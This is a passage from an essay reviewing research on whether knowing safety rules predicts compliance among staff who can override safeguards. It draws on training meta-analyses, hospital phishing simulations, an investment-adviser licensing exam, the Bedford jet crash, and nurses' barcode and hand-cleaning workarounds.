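If this holds up, knowledge predicts compliance mainly among people whose supervisors regularly tell them how they are doing. Staff who can override controls often work alone or at night, where they may get little feedback. Even if they know the rules well, they may therefore resemble the workers for whom knowledge predicted little. The evidence is thin, however, because teams averaged about three workers, the feedback questions were about the job in general rather than safety, and workers, not supervisors, supplied the answers.

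In *Linking safety knowledge to safety behaviours*, Kao, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2019) studied 177 workers and 42 supervisors at an energy construction company. Supervisors' own attitudes to safety strengthened the link between workers' attitudes and performance, but did not affect the direct link between knowledge and performance. According to the paper, knowledge leads workers to put safety first, and they act on this more readily under a supervisor who does the same.

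Kao's attitude questions also bear on neutralisation, the theory that people who accept a rule find excuses for breaking it. Workers said whether it is sometimes necessary to take safety shortcuts to get a job done on time, which is close to the excuse called the "defence of necessity". Those who rejected such statements reported better performance, even among workers with equal self-rated knowledge. In the same analysis, a one-point difference in this attitude was associated with a slightly larger difference in reported performance than a one-point difference in knowledge (0.33 against 0.26). The theory predicts this pattern, but the attitude measure had an advantage because it came from the same survey as the performance measure, while knowledge was measured a year earlier.

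### Why a test that everyone passes cannot rank insiders

Even if the surveys are right, and scores on a written test used in place of self-ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with compliance across a whole workforce, the test might not help a manager choose among her key-holders. She has already restricted the keys to people who did well on it, so their scores vary less than those of the whole workforce.

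Range restriction is easiest to see by measuring everything in standard deviations of the whole workforce. Call the full correlation R. Each extra standard deviation of test score then goes with R more compliance, and the scatter of individuals around that line has a variance of 1 - R². Now look only at the key-holders, whose scores have a standard deviation of u instead of 1. The line has the same slope and the scatter is as wide as before, but differences in score now account for a variance of only u²R². The correlation among key-holders is therefore

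r' = uR / √(1 - R² + u²R²)

If the standard deviation of scores is 3 marks out of 20 across the whole workforce and 0.9 marks among key-holders, u is 0.3. With R = 0.46, the numerator is 0.138 and the square root is about 0.90, so r' is about 0.15. The table gives r' for other values, including a lower R of 0.20 in case shared bias accounts for much of the survey correlation.

| Spread of key-holders' scores, as a share of the full spread (u) | If R = 0.20 | If R = 0.46 | If R = 0.60 |
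|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.15 is of little use for choosing people. If scores and compliance both follow bell curves, someone with an above-average score has about a 55 per cent chance of above-average compliance at that correlation, compared with about 65 per cent at a correlation of 0.46 and 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Scores cannot rank key-holders if they all get the same mark or if the employer records only that they passed.

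A plant that tested whether safety knowledge predicts compliance among its own staff would probably learn nothing. A researcher using the usual significance test needs about 35 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.46, and more than 300 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.15. With 40 key-holders, she would miss a real correlation of 0.15 about 85 per cent of the time, and might then report that knowing the rules makes no difference.

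That would be a mistake, because the slope has not changed. The test may be keeping people who do not know the rules away from the keys, as intended, but it can no longer distinguish between the people who have passed.

The formula assumes that employers select on test scores alone, but real employers also consider conduct, which can distort the correlation further and may even reverse it. Suppose a manager gives keys to anyone with an excellent score or a spotless record. Key-holders with lower scores will then all have spotless records, while some with excellent scores will not. The better scorers will therefore look less compliant among key-holders, even if they are more compliant across the whole workforce.

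Harder questions are sometimes the remedy. If key-holders differ in what they know but all score 19 or 20 on an easy test, a harder one will spread out their scores and may predict compliance better. If they really do know the rules equally well, their scores on a harder test will mostly reflect luck or memory for obscure clauses. Before paying for a new test, the manager could ask a few key-holders to explain, without notes, when they may open the guard and who has to sign. If their answers differ, a harder test may be worth having.

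## Experiments that change what staff are taught or tested on

A harder test would show the manager more about what her key-holders know, but not whether teaching them more would change what they do. To find that out, researchers have to change what people learn and then see how they behave. Many have done this with ordinary safety courses. Others have studied simulated attacks on hospital staff and a change in a licensing exam for American investment advisers.

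### What safety courses achieve on average

Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, combined 666 effects from 157 studies in a range of industries. Training had a standardised effect of 1.18 on learning and 0.61 on transfer, which is how much people used what they learned on the job. The effect on indicators of safety was only 0.26.

If the measures follow bell curves, the average trained person scores higher on knowledge than about 88 per cent of untrained people and applies that knowledge at work better than about 73 per cent of them. On the safety indicators, the average trained person or organisation does better than about 60 per cent of untrained ones, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. These figures may come from different studies, so they do not track one group of workers from training through to accidents. Some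 decline in the effect between knowledge and safety is also unavoidable, because a plant's safety depends on equipment, staffing and luck as well as on what its workers learned.

They also found that training generally had weaker effects when it aimed to protect outsiders rather than the employees themselves, which matters particularly for people who can bypass controls. The technician's guard protects her own hands, so a good course gives her a selfish reason to keep it shut. A colleague whose key controls a vent upwind of a housing estate has less to lose by using it. Nurses, traders and AI system administrators also work under rules that mainly protect other people, whereas pilots share their passengers' risk. The overall averages are therefore probably too optimistic for staff whose rules protect the public.

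Part of that gap may come from measurement. A course on lifting can change how a worker lifts, which an observer can see. A course on infection control may change a nurse's behaviour just as much but barely move the infection rate, which depends on dozens of colleagues.

### Smaller gains in dangerous industries

Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, pooled 100 samples from 90 reports and separated compliance from voluntary safety behaviour. Training raised knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations and compliance by 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). An effect of 0.52 means that the average trained worker complies more than about 70 per cent of untrained workers do.

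Results varied widely around that average. Hutchinson and colleagues estimate that the true effect on compliance has a standard deviation of 0.66 across settings. If those effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, training would reduce compliance in about one setting in five. The danger of the industry explained some of the variation.

| Effect of training on | Low-risk industries | High-risk industries |
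|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Voluntary safety behaviour | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Motivation | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| Safety climate | 0.01 | 0.36 |

(The high-risk figure for voluntary behaviour and the low-risk figures for motivation and climate could all be zero.)

Hutchinson and colleagues expected smaller gains in dangerous industries, on the theory that people adjust their caution to the danger around them. Someone who works beside a furnace would already be careful, so a course would have less to add. If that is right, the 0.38 is not a sign of bad training. But the theory also predicted smaller gains in motivation and climate in dangerous industries, and those gains were larger.

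In high-risk industries, training improved knowledge about as much as elsewhere and motivation much more, yet compliance improved less. This fits poorly with the view that knowledge, skill and motivation determine compliance, but it is weak evidence because motivation was measured in only nine samples, with 510 people in total.

The risk labels are also crude. An industry counted as high-risk if its main hazards were violence, transport accidents, fire or harmful substances, and as low-risk if they were falls, strain or contact with objects and equipment. Hospitals are therefore high-risk, and a factory where machinery is the main danger is low-risk. The technician's chemical plant would probably count as high-risk because of its chemicals, even though her interlock protects people from moving blades.

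A more serious weakness is that 59 of the samples had no control group, so the researchers compared the same workers before and after a course. Suppose the technician's plant orders a course because someone has just lost a finger, and the accident makes everyone keep the guards shut for the next month. Researchers using this method would credit the course with the effect of the accident. Workers may also score better on a test simply because they have seen it before.

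Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of studies with and without control groups. For compliance this is fairly reassuring, as the estimated difference was only 0.12. For knowledge the estimated difference was 1.38, which is larger than the pooled effect. Because even a difference that large was not significant, the check cannot rule out a serious bias in the knowledge result.

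### How much of the gain comes from knowledge?

Courses teach rules, but they also remind people that managers care, and some frighten them. In the pooled studies, training raised motivation by 0.78, nearly as much as it raised knowledge.

The 2009 survey model offers a rough way to divide the credit, since it put the direct effects on safety performance at 0.41 for knowledge and 0.30 for motivation. Applying those to the gains from training gives

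(0.41 × 0.87) + (0.30 × 0.78) ≈ 0.59

The actual gains were 0.52 for compliance and 0.25 for voluntary behaviour, so the survey and trial results for compliance are roughly similar. Many of the trials also relied on workers' own reports, though, so they don't independently confirm the surveys. About two-fifths of the predicted gain comes from motivation, so even if a course clearly improves compliance, that is poor evidence that knowing the rules caused the whole improvement.

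The training method may matter as much as the content. In *The Dread Factor*, Burke, Salvador and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier studies to compare highly engaging training, such as hands-on practice, with less engaging training, such as lectures. Engaging training improved knowledge and performance considerably more when the possible accidents were severe, but the two kinds did about equally well when the possible accidents were mild.

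This may help explain the small average gain in dangerous industries, if many courses there consisted of slides. Hutchinson and colleagues found that longer courses did not have larger effects, but hours are a poor measure of engagement, since a long course can still be a lecture. The result is a reason to have the technician rehearse the false alarm at the panel, including the call to the supervisor, rather than reread the guard rule.

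### Accidents

Hutchinson and colleagues found only three studies that reported accidents or injuries, too few to pool. In a randomised trial in Chinese factories, injuries fell significantly after training in which workers took an active part. A safety course for carpenters in Washington State was associated with a reduction in injury claims, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The third study followed young people into their first jobs and found significantly fewer injuries over two years among those who had received safety education at school.

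In a much larger experiment, Brahm et al. (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, encouraged owners and managers in some of 12,761 small and medium-sized firms to work with their staff on safety. The encouragement led to more safety training and to fewer and less severe accidents. This is unusually good evidence that a firm can reduce accidents, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training, because managers who start talking to workers about safety may also fix a broken guard or drop an impossible deadline.

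### Simulated attacks on hospital staff

Phishing is the use of deceptive emails to get people to click a link or give away a password. Many employers send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. Researchers can use these records to see what people do when they do not know they are being tested.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The campaigns used ten emails and reached over 19,500 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing.

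Staff who had recently taken the annual course were no less likely to click. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failure by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a fall of about 2 per cent over a year. Staff whose training was older therefore did marginally better, if there was any difference.

The timing depended mostly on when people joined and when they last completed the course, and was not randomly assigned. The comparison also doesn't directly show how people who never took the course would do. Staff would do equally well one month and eleven months after the course if it had a lasting effect or if it had no effect. Ho and colleagues favour the second explanation, because earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappear within about five months. That seems reasonable, but only a group without the annual course could settle it.

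The organisation did randomise a different kind of training. It divided staff into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on a fake email immediately saw a page of advice. The advice was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about that particular email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

The advice helped a little. The training groups had 9.5 per cent lower odds of failing a later simulation, and their average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email made a much larger difference. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once.

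The 1.7 points understate the effect of a page on the people who saw it, because staff who never clicked received no advice. About 10 per cent had clicked after the first month. If a third of the staff in the training groups had seen a page by a typical later month, and only those people benefited, their failure rate would have been about 5 points lower. Many of them hardly looked at the page, since more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds and staff completed only 24 per cent of the sessions.

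Staff who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than those who received one but had not finished it. They chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since people who finished the plain-text version did no better than those who didn't finish it. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish it may be more careful than those who finish the plain-text version.

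Earlier trials are consistent with a small effect or none. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and others of 14,000 corporate employees, in which those who received training after a click did worse than those who received nothing. In a later, smaller study, Lain and others found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for the next failure. The training may therefore work mainly by deterring employees, as a warning does, rather than by teaching them.

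Past behaviour predicts clicking better than any of this training does. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most of this repetition reflects lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and then being shown an advice page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Because every click led to a page, the effect of the page cannot be separated from the effect of the click using these logs.

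### Why being deceived is different from breaking a rule

These trials are the best evidence on whether routine training changes behaviour, but they mostly measure errors rather than decisions to break a rule. A nurse who clicks on a fake holiday notice intends to read about her holidays. She may know that she should not open suspicious links but fail to notice that this one is suspicious, which is a mistake, or perhaps a slip at the end of a long shift.

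The technician with a late batch already knows that the guard is open and that she has no permit, so a course that fails to make people more attentive to email might still influence her decision. A course that does improve attention might also have no effect on someone who has already decided to take a shortcut. The trials do give reason to doubt that staff who completed a course, or did well on its final quiz, will behave differently months later. Better evidence on deliberate rule-breaking comes from finance.

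### An exam with fewer questions about ethics

In the United States, many people who already sell investments take an exam called the Series 66 to qualify as investment advisers. Until 2010, about 80 per cent of its questions covered rules and ethics and 20 per cent covered technical matters, as Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught*, explains. The exam then changed to give the two equal weight. The new outline, NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), took effect on 1 January 2010 and includes topics such as financial ratios and the time value of money. (NASAA is the association of state securities regulators that designs the exam.)

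The exam change created something close to an experiment on whether ethics questions prevent fraud, though that was not its purpose. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017.

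Comparing colleagues removes many other explanations. Two advisers in the same branch in 2014 have the same sales targets, compliance department and local market, so these cannot easily explain why only one gets into trouble. The method also avoids range restriction. Everyone in the comparison passed, but their individual scores do not matter because the change altered what a whole group had to study.

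Advisers who passed before 2010 had usually been qualified for longer than those who passed later, and they entered the role at a different point in the financial crisis. Kowaleski and colleagues were able to control for experience because people take the exam at different stages, on average after five years in the industry, so two people who began selling investments in 2005 could have passed different versions. But someone who qualifies after four years may differ from someone who waits six in ways the data don't record, and the controls can't account for those differences.

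The pass mark for the Series 66 also rose to 75 per cent on the same day, 1 January 2010, according to the Hedge Fund Law Blog, a trade site. This probably strengthens the finding. If weaker candidates misbehave more, the higher pass mark should have improved the later group's behaviour by excluding some of them, but the later group behaved worse.

### Did advisers learn rules or learn what is acceptable?

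The extra questions could have worked just by informing people, since an adviser who never learned when she may hold a client's money could break that rule by accident. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam also changed what advisers considered acceptable, and that neither awareness of specific rules nor differences in who chose to qualify fully explain the result.

They also found that advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave when their employer had a scandal. At Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, these advisers were the most likely to leave. Their departures from a firm also predicted scandals there the following year. No rule on the exam required anyone to resign, so knowledge of the rules alone does not explain why they left.

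The advisers may have left out of self-interest, since an adviser with a clean record has more to lose from association with a tainted employer. Sutherland, quoted by MIT Sloan, suggests that ethics training can work by making people value their reputation more, as well as by making misconduct psychologically harder for them. The first effect could lead advisers to leave without any change of conscience.

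The reduction in ethics questions had the largest effect on the least experienced advisers and little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct as financial representatives. Sutherland calls this priming, meaning that early exposure to the rules prepares people to behave well later. By analogy, a plant might improve compliance more by teaching new technicians properly before they receive a key than by sending a habitual rule-breaker on a refresher course.

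### How large is a reduction of one-fourth?

A reduction of a quarter is large in relative terms, but misconduct is rare. Sutherland reports that about 8 per cent of American financial representatives and advisers have some misconduct on their records. That figure covers their whole careers so far, so the rate in any one year must be far lower.

As an invented example, suppose that 8 in 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam commit misconduct in a given year. If the rate were one-fourth lower among those who passed the older exam, it would be 6 in 1,000. An employer with 500 advisers would then have about one fewer case each year if they had all passed the older exam instead of the newer one. If that case were a theft, preventing it could easily justify thirty more exam questions.

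The same difference would be almost useless for deciding whom to trust. In this example, 99.2 per cent of one group and 99.4 per cent of the other do nothing wrong that year. If half the advisers had passed each version, the correlation between version and conduct would be about 0.01.

The misconduct measure comes from BrokerCheck, a public database of advisers' records, so it misses misconduct that nobody discovered or reported. If studying the rules made some advisers better at hiding misconduct, the older exam would look more effective than it was. The measure also counts simple oversights, such as failing to tell a client about a risk, together with forged signatures and theft, so some of the reduction may be in errors rather than deliberate violations.

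Advisers resemble insiders in that they have authorised access to other people's savings, and some could get round a safeguard by forging a signature. But the study does not separate advisers who can bypass their firm's controls, such as branch managers who approve their own transactions, from those who cannot.

### A trial in which the rules did not sink in

C-LAB's *Do anti-bribery policies actually improve employee knowledge* (2025) reports a different experiment, which tested whether a clearer written policy would make employees less willing to pay bribes. Researchers randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to receive a traditional 19-page policy in legal language, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated summary, or no policy (the control group). The employees then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company,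 and played a bribery game with real incentives.

None of the three policies improved knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt choices, according to the abstract in Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Is Less More?*. Because the policies did not increase knowledge, the trial could not test whether knowing the rules better would reduce corrupt choices. It shows only that people may learn nothing from being given a document, even a one-page one.

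Employees did act in line with what they believed was normal in the company. This fits the evidence from the advisers, but the researchers had not changed anyone's beliefs about what was normal, so people who wanted to take the bribe may have persuaded themselves that everybody does.

### Why the results differ

The apparent contrast between the hospital and licensing exam results is partly due to the units used. In relative terms, advice after a click reduced the odds of failure by about a tenth, while the older exam reduced misconduct by a fourth. In absolute terms, the advice prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails, compared with the 2 cases per 1,000 advisers in the invented example.

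Effort probably explains some of the remaining difference. People study for a licensing exam because they cannot get the job without it, whereas many hospital staff closed the advice page immediately. Effort cannot explain all of the difference, because the annual course was compulsory and recent completion still had no detectable effect.

Prior knowledge may matter more. Teaching a rule has the most effect where few people know it. Someone about to become an adviser has new duties to learn, while a nurse taking the same security course for the sixth time probably has little left to learn. The two studies also measured different things. Knowing a rule does not help someone who fails to notice that it applies, but many advisers who cheated a client must have noticed.

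I think the exam study is the better guide to the technician's decision at night, and the annual course study is the better guide to her yearly refresher. If so, the training she received before she got the key may still affect her conduct, while another year's certificate adds little. This is an inference, because neither study observed anyone in her position.

A company with many plants could test the effect of a new course by randomly choosing which key-holders take it this year, then counting overrides without a permit in logs that the key-holders cannot alter. If 20 per cent of them normally make at least one such override a year and the course reduces that to 15 per cent, the company would need about 900 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For misuse as rare as in the adviser example, it would need about 27,000 in each group. Most employers would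 therefore have to pool their key-holders with those of other firms to find out whether a course reduces routine shortcuts, and could hardly ever find out whether it prevents rare abuse.

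## Observation of trained staff who can skip or defeat a safeguard

Employers that cannot run such a trial may still have records of what trained staff do when nothing forces them to follow a rule. Flight recorders, barcode scanners and badge sensors collect these records during ordinary work, and some researchers have followed staff and recorded their behavior on a form. The pilots and hospital staff in these records could easily skip a safeguard and often did. None of the researchers also gave them a written test, so the records show how often trained people comply, but not whether those who know the rules best comply most.

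### The crash at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off at Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. All seven people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had left the gust lock on. A gust lock holds the rudder and other main control surfaces still on a parked aircraft to prevent wind damage.

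After starting the engines, a pilot is supposed to move each of these surfaces as far as it will go in both directions. This check would have revealed the lock at once. The crew did not do it that night, and data from the aircraft's recorder showed that they had skipped all or part of it before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB concluded that the omission was intentional and habitual, which makes it a routine violation in Reason's terms.

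Both pilots almost certainly knew about the check. Each had completed a refresher course eight months earlier, with 16 hours in the classroom and 12 in a simulator, and the course counted as his proficiency check. Together they had almost 30,000 hours of flying experience. The older man was also the company's chief pilot, responsible for making sure crews followed its procedures. In 2012 an outside auditor reported that the annual simulator checks covered the proper use of checklists. If so, the two men could use checklists properly when examined, even though they almost never did on ordinary flights, and their employer could not infer their habits from their passing results.

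A pilot who had flown with the younger man a few times, several years before the crash, told investigators that he knew the checklists very well and did a complete control check before each of their flights. His habits may have changed since then, or they may have depended on who he flew with, and by 2014 the two men flew this aircraft only with each other.

The NTSB thinks the two pilots probably drifted into skipping the check. When a routine check never finds a fault, pilots may start to see it as less important, and two people who always fly together have no newcomer to notice what they leave out. Large airlines rotate their crews, so their pilots have to work in a standard way with colleagues they have just met. But there is little hard evidence about this crew's motives, because both men died and nobody else had flown with them recently.

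Deterrence theory also fits these facts. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist, and the owners warned in a letter that pilots could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures. But the company did not monitor its flight data, outsiders did not regularly observe its pilots, and the 2012 auditor did not see a flight. Although the threatened penalty was severe, the chance of being caught was close to zero. The case counts against the idea that self-interest is enough to make people comply, since the check protected the pilots' own lives as well as their passengers'.

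### What the crew did not know

A second safeguard, an interlock, should have stopped the throttle levers at 6 degrees while the gust lock was on, a setting that gives far too little power for takeoff. Investigators tested nine other G-IVs and found that the levers moved three to four times that far. The pilot at the controls probably felt the levers stop earlier than usual. He engaged the automatic throttle anyway, and the extra force probably broke a pin in the lock handle, which let the levers move further.

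After one of the pilots realised that the controls were locked, the crew had about 11 seconds to stop the aircraft on the pavement. One of them cut the hydraulic pressure to the controls about six seconds into that time. Some G-IV pilots used this unapproved method to release the gust lock without shutting down the engines. It works when the aircraft is parked or taxiing slowly, but at takeoff speed the air pushes so hard on the tail surfaces that the lock is unlikely to release. The NTSB attributes part of the fatal delay in stopping to the crew's incomplete understanding of the lock.

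The knowledge that mattered at Bedford was therefore of how the lock worked, not of the rule, and an ordinary test of the checklist would not have revealed the gap. The pilots knew a way round the lock but did not know when that method would fail. Anyone who picks up an unofficial technique from colleagues faces the same danger. The technician, for example, might have learned to clear a false alarm by switching the guard sensor off and on again, without knowing that the blades can restart when she does it.

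### Flight-control checks on 143,756 flights

One crash cannot show how common the habit was. The NTSB cited safety audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. At least one intentional departure from procedure occurred on 49 per cent of those flights. But the NTSB found no figures on flight-control checks in business aviation, so it asked the industry to produce some.

*Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), published by the NBAA, the trade association for American business aviation, used recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as complete only if every required control surface moved through its full range, with an allowance for sensor accuracy. Crews made no valid check of any surface on 2.03 per cent of flights and only a partial check on another 15.62 per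 cent, so nearly 18 flights in every 100 did not comply.

Many of the partial checks may have been errors. A pilot who pushes a rudder pedal most of the way down may believe that he has done the check, and NBAA noted that manufacturers describe it in different ways. A complete omission can also be a lapse. An NTSB safety alert, issued after a series of accidents with locked controls, linked such omissions to interruptions, distractions and time pressure as well as complacency. A single missed check among the 143,756 flights is therefore not strong evidence that the crew decided to skip it. The Bedford crew's record is strong evidence of a decision because a crew is unlikely to forget the same step that consistently.

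The true rate across business aviation could well be higher, because the flights came from operators with a flight data monitoring programme. Only about 1 per cent of business operators had one, and those operators were probably more careful than the rest.

The average also doesn't show how much crews differ. Suppose crews like the one at Bedford, who skip 98 per cent of their checks, made 18 per cent of the flights and everyone else always complied. The overall rate would be about 17.6 per cent. It would be the same if every crew skipped or shortened slightly more than one check in six. A manager could identify the offenders almost perfectly from a few past flights in the first case, but could not use past flights to tell crews apart in the second. NBAA used data that did not identify the operators and published only totals, so it's impossible to say which case is closer to the truth.

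The crash also gave business pilots a vivid reminder of why the check exists, and the preliminary accident report appeared within two weeks. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80 per cent before the crash and 1.47 per cent afterwards. But overall non-compliance hardly changed after the final accident report came out in September 2015. It averaged 17.66 per cent until then and 17.58 per cent in the following three months.

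The monthly figures suggest an explanation. In January 2013, crews skipped the check on 6.29 per cent of flights and did only part of it on 11.36 per cent. The total, 17.65 per cent, is almost exactly the three-year average, but complete omissions made up far more of it. Some crews may therefore have moved from skipping the check to doing part of it, while few moved to doing it all. January 2013 was sixteen months before the crash, so some of this shift may have had nothing to do with the news. A change in which aircraft supplied data could also have produced the same figures. Pilots who already knew the rule had learned how dangerous breaking it could be, yet full compliance did not noticeably improve.

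### Nurses who get round barcode checks

Hospital nurses often work with barcode systems, which are more like the technician's interlock. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the prescription and gives a warning if they do not match. Every nurse who uses the system can override the warning or give the medicine without a successful scan, but has to enter a reason. The system logs each override.

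Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals. They observed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override logs from four. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses left out a step, such as scanning the patient. Others scanned copies of patients' barcodes, which staff had stuck to doorjambs, carts or scanners, or wore in bunches on their sleeves. Some muted the warning sound to avoid disturbing patients.

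Nurses also bypassed the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk medicine, but the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking.

Koppel and colleagues list 31 probable causes of these workarounds, and only a few concern what nurses know. Some nurses had too little training on the system. Others, especially agency staff and nurses who had moved between units, were unaware of hospital policies, and some did not realise that scanning made patients safer. Most of the other causes were practical. Batteries went flat, carts did not fit into patients' rooms, patients chewed their wristbands, and labels reminding staff to scan a medicine sometimes covered its barcode. The pharmacy might also send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

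A long list of practical causes does not prove that they matter more than ignorance, because one cause could account for most of the workarounds. The logs at least provide some numbers. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3 per cent of medicines, and the patient check on 4.2 per cent of the occasions when they gave a patient medicine. These were the main reasons they entered, together with the rare claim that scanning was unnecessary:

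| Reason for the override | Medicine checks | Patient checks |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, with no further detail | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Unusual packaging or patient's own medicine | 1,385 | 8 |
| Dose or form differed from the order | 1,098 | 0 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Scanning did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
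| Location unsuitable for scanning | 13 | 373 |
| Scanning unnecessary | 3 | 1 |

(Some overrides may appear under more than one reason.)

Staff justified only four overrides by saying that scanning was unnecessary. But hardly anyone will record on a hospital computer that they did not know the policy or did not want to make the effort. A nurse who wants to save time can instead write that the barcode would not scan, a vague explanation given for roughly three-quarters of the medicine overrides. Many of those barcodes probably were faulty, but the log does not show which ones.

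The log also misses some of the worst workarounds. When a nurse scans the copy on the doorjamb, the computer finds a perfect match and records full compliance. Yet the 10.3 per cent includes nurses who followed the procedure for overriding a torn label. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often nurses break the rules, and it could be too high or too low. Incident reports may be incomplete too. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of research on workarounds, includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

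### What observers saw on Dutch wards

Observers can record workarounds that do not appear in a log. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), three trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. They used at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 administrations. *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) describes a smaller Norwegian study that found departures from policy in more than half of its observations of 44 nurses.

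The Dutch figure is six times the American override rate, but the hospitals, years and systems all differed, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the method of recording. Not all the Dutch workarounds were violations, either. More than a quarter involved scanning the patient, and these included cases where the patient had no barcode on their wrist. A nurse cannot follow the scanning rule without a barcode, however well she knows it.

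Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). They were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the morning one. Odds ratios can make differences in frequency sound larger than they are. If nurses on the better-staffed wards used a workaround half the time, for example, an odds ratio of 5.6 would mean that nurses on the busier wards used one about 85 per cent of the time.

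Some of the apparent workload effect may be a difference between hospitals. The average ranged from four patients per nurse at one hospital to seven at another, and each hospital had its own software. If a hospital with more patients per nurse also had a clumsier scanning system, workload would look more important than it is.

Van der Veen and colleagues found that nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly less likely to use workarounds than newer nurses. If ignorance of the procedure were the main cause, we would expect newer nurses to use more of them. But years of experience are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, and only 36 of the registered nurses had two years' experience or less, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

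### Hand cleaning over a twelve-hour shift

Hospital workers are supposed to clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room, but no lock or scanner forces them to. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 13.7 million occasions when 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Staff wore radio badges, and the system counted any visit of 20 seconds or longer, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. About two-thirds of the caregivers were nurses and only 4 per cent were doctors, so the results mainly describe nurses.

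Staff cleaned their hands on about 43 per cent of occasions in the first hour of work and 35 per cent in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015). Using a regression, Dai and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a shift, about a fifth of the starting level.

Staff do not forget the hand-washing rule during a shift and relearn it overnight, so loss of knowledge cannot explain the fall in compliance. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* attributes it to fatigue. The other results support this. Compliance fell further when the work was more intense, and it was higher after a longer break between shifts. Both the fall during a shift and the recovery after a longer break were greater among people who had worked more hours in the previous week.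 Staff may also do different tasks late in a shift, perhaps handing out medicines instead of washing patients, but that would not explain why a longer break improves compliance on the next shift.

A tired nurse might skip cleaning her hands because she forgot or because she decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and the badge records the same thing either way. A reminder at the door would help if she forgot but might do little if she chose to skip it.

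The low starting level of compliance matters as much as the fall. If 95 per cent of staff know the rule, as in the earlier guard-rule example, and overall compliance is 43 per cent, the correlation between knowing the rule and following it on a given occasion is at most 0.20. That limit applies even if staff who do not know the rule never clean their hands. A hospital that tested its staff on hand cleaning would therefore find, at best, a weak relation between test scores and compliance.

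These hospitals also monitored their staff electronically, so compliance may be even lower elsewhere. However, UCLA Anderson Review reports that the gains under such monitoring peaked at month 20 and then faded.

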